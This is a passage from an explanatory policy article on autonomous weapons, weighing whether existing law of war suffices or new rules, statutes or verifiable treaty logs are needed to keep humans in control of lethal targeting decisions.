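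These statements are compatible, but they are too vague to limit anything yet. Both an officer who launches a swarm and one who approves each of its targets are "involved" in what it does. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. A written version of what Bessent described would go much further, and its wording would show whether the two governments meant the same thing.

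### The case that existing law is enough

The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the law of war applies to all weapons, including future ones. Opponents of new rules draw on this to argue that an autonomous drone that cannot tell a tank from a school bus is already illegal to use where there are school buses, whether or not its maker calls it intelligent. Russia made a version of this argument in Geneva.

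They add that only scrupulous states would follow new rules, which would give an advantage to states that cheated. Autonomy is harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because it may be a setting in a drone's software that an army could switch on the night before an attack. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date in six months, and that the United States has to consider what its adversaries are introducing.

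The worry about cheating is serious, but it also applies to most of the law of war, and few people conclude that a careful army should give that up. Rules also help inside a careful army, since a legal officer who wants to stop a strike needs a rule to cite. The worry is strongest as an argument against a ban that would leave one side defenceless, for example against drone attacks too fast for people to answer. It is much weaker as an argument against a duty to keep records, which would put a scrupulous state at little disadvantage even if its enemy kept none.

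### The case for new rules

Critics of this limit accept that existing law applies to AI, but reply that it leaves too much open, so "any lawful use" permits many things that most people would expect a rule to forbid. The people who drafted the law assumed that a person would look at a target and decide whether to attack. They had no reason to specify how long the person must look, what error rate is too high, or whether one approval may cover 200 attacks. The commander in the earlier example of 200 nominations could skip worthwhile checks and probably still avoid conviction at the International Criminal Court.

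Policy fills some of these gaps, but the people it restrains can withdraw it. The more the safeguards slowed a government down in a long war, the more reason it would have to drop them. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an "inadequate response" to the dangers.

This argument is stronger at present for a statute than for a treaty. A treaty that Russia will accept may add nothing, while Congress could set a minimum standard for American forces without other countries' consent. Rounds's worry that rules will become obsolete is also easier to address in a statute than he suggests, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and could revise the standard as often as the Pentagon now has to review its own.

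### Hard cases for military lawyers

Researchers could test whether existing law is clear enough. They could give 40 military lawyers from several countries descriptions of the same ten attacks and ask each lawyer, working alone, which were lawful. In one, a drone hunts tanks on a road where one in twenty of the vehicles it attacks will be a tractor. In another, an officer approves a target after twenty seconds, although a second source was available. If nearly all the lawyers agreed, the case for new rules would be much weaker. If they divided evenly over the twenty-second check, commanders would have no usable rule on it, and what "any lawful use" allowed would depend on which lawyer they asked.

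The Pentagon could help show how much the directive restrains it by publishing, each year, how many weapons went to senior review and how many were approved, refused or exempted by waiver. These totals would reveal no secrets about any weapon. A year without refusals could mean that the reviews were lax, but it could also mean that engineers had dropped bad designs before review. More waivers than reviews in a year would be clear evidence that the directive does little to restrain the Pentagon.

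The claim that only scrupulous states would obey a ban needs a different test. After an exercise, organisers could give inspectors 20 identical drones and ask which half had chosen their own targets. The inspectors would rely on sealed logs, which the drones' owners would first try to alter. If the owners failed and the inspectors could identify the drones, a treaty could require such logs. If the owners could fake the logs, the sceptics would be right that nobody could verify a ban, and its supporters would have to argue that it restrained the states that meant to keep it.

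None of these tests can establish whether a person should decide on each killing even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. The directive leaves that choice to officials for each weapon. The Senate's draft emphasizes responsibility but mostly does the same, except for nuclear weapons.
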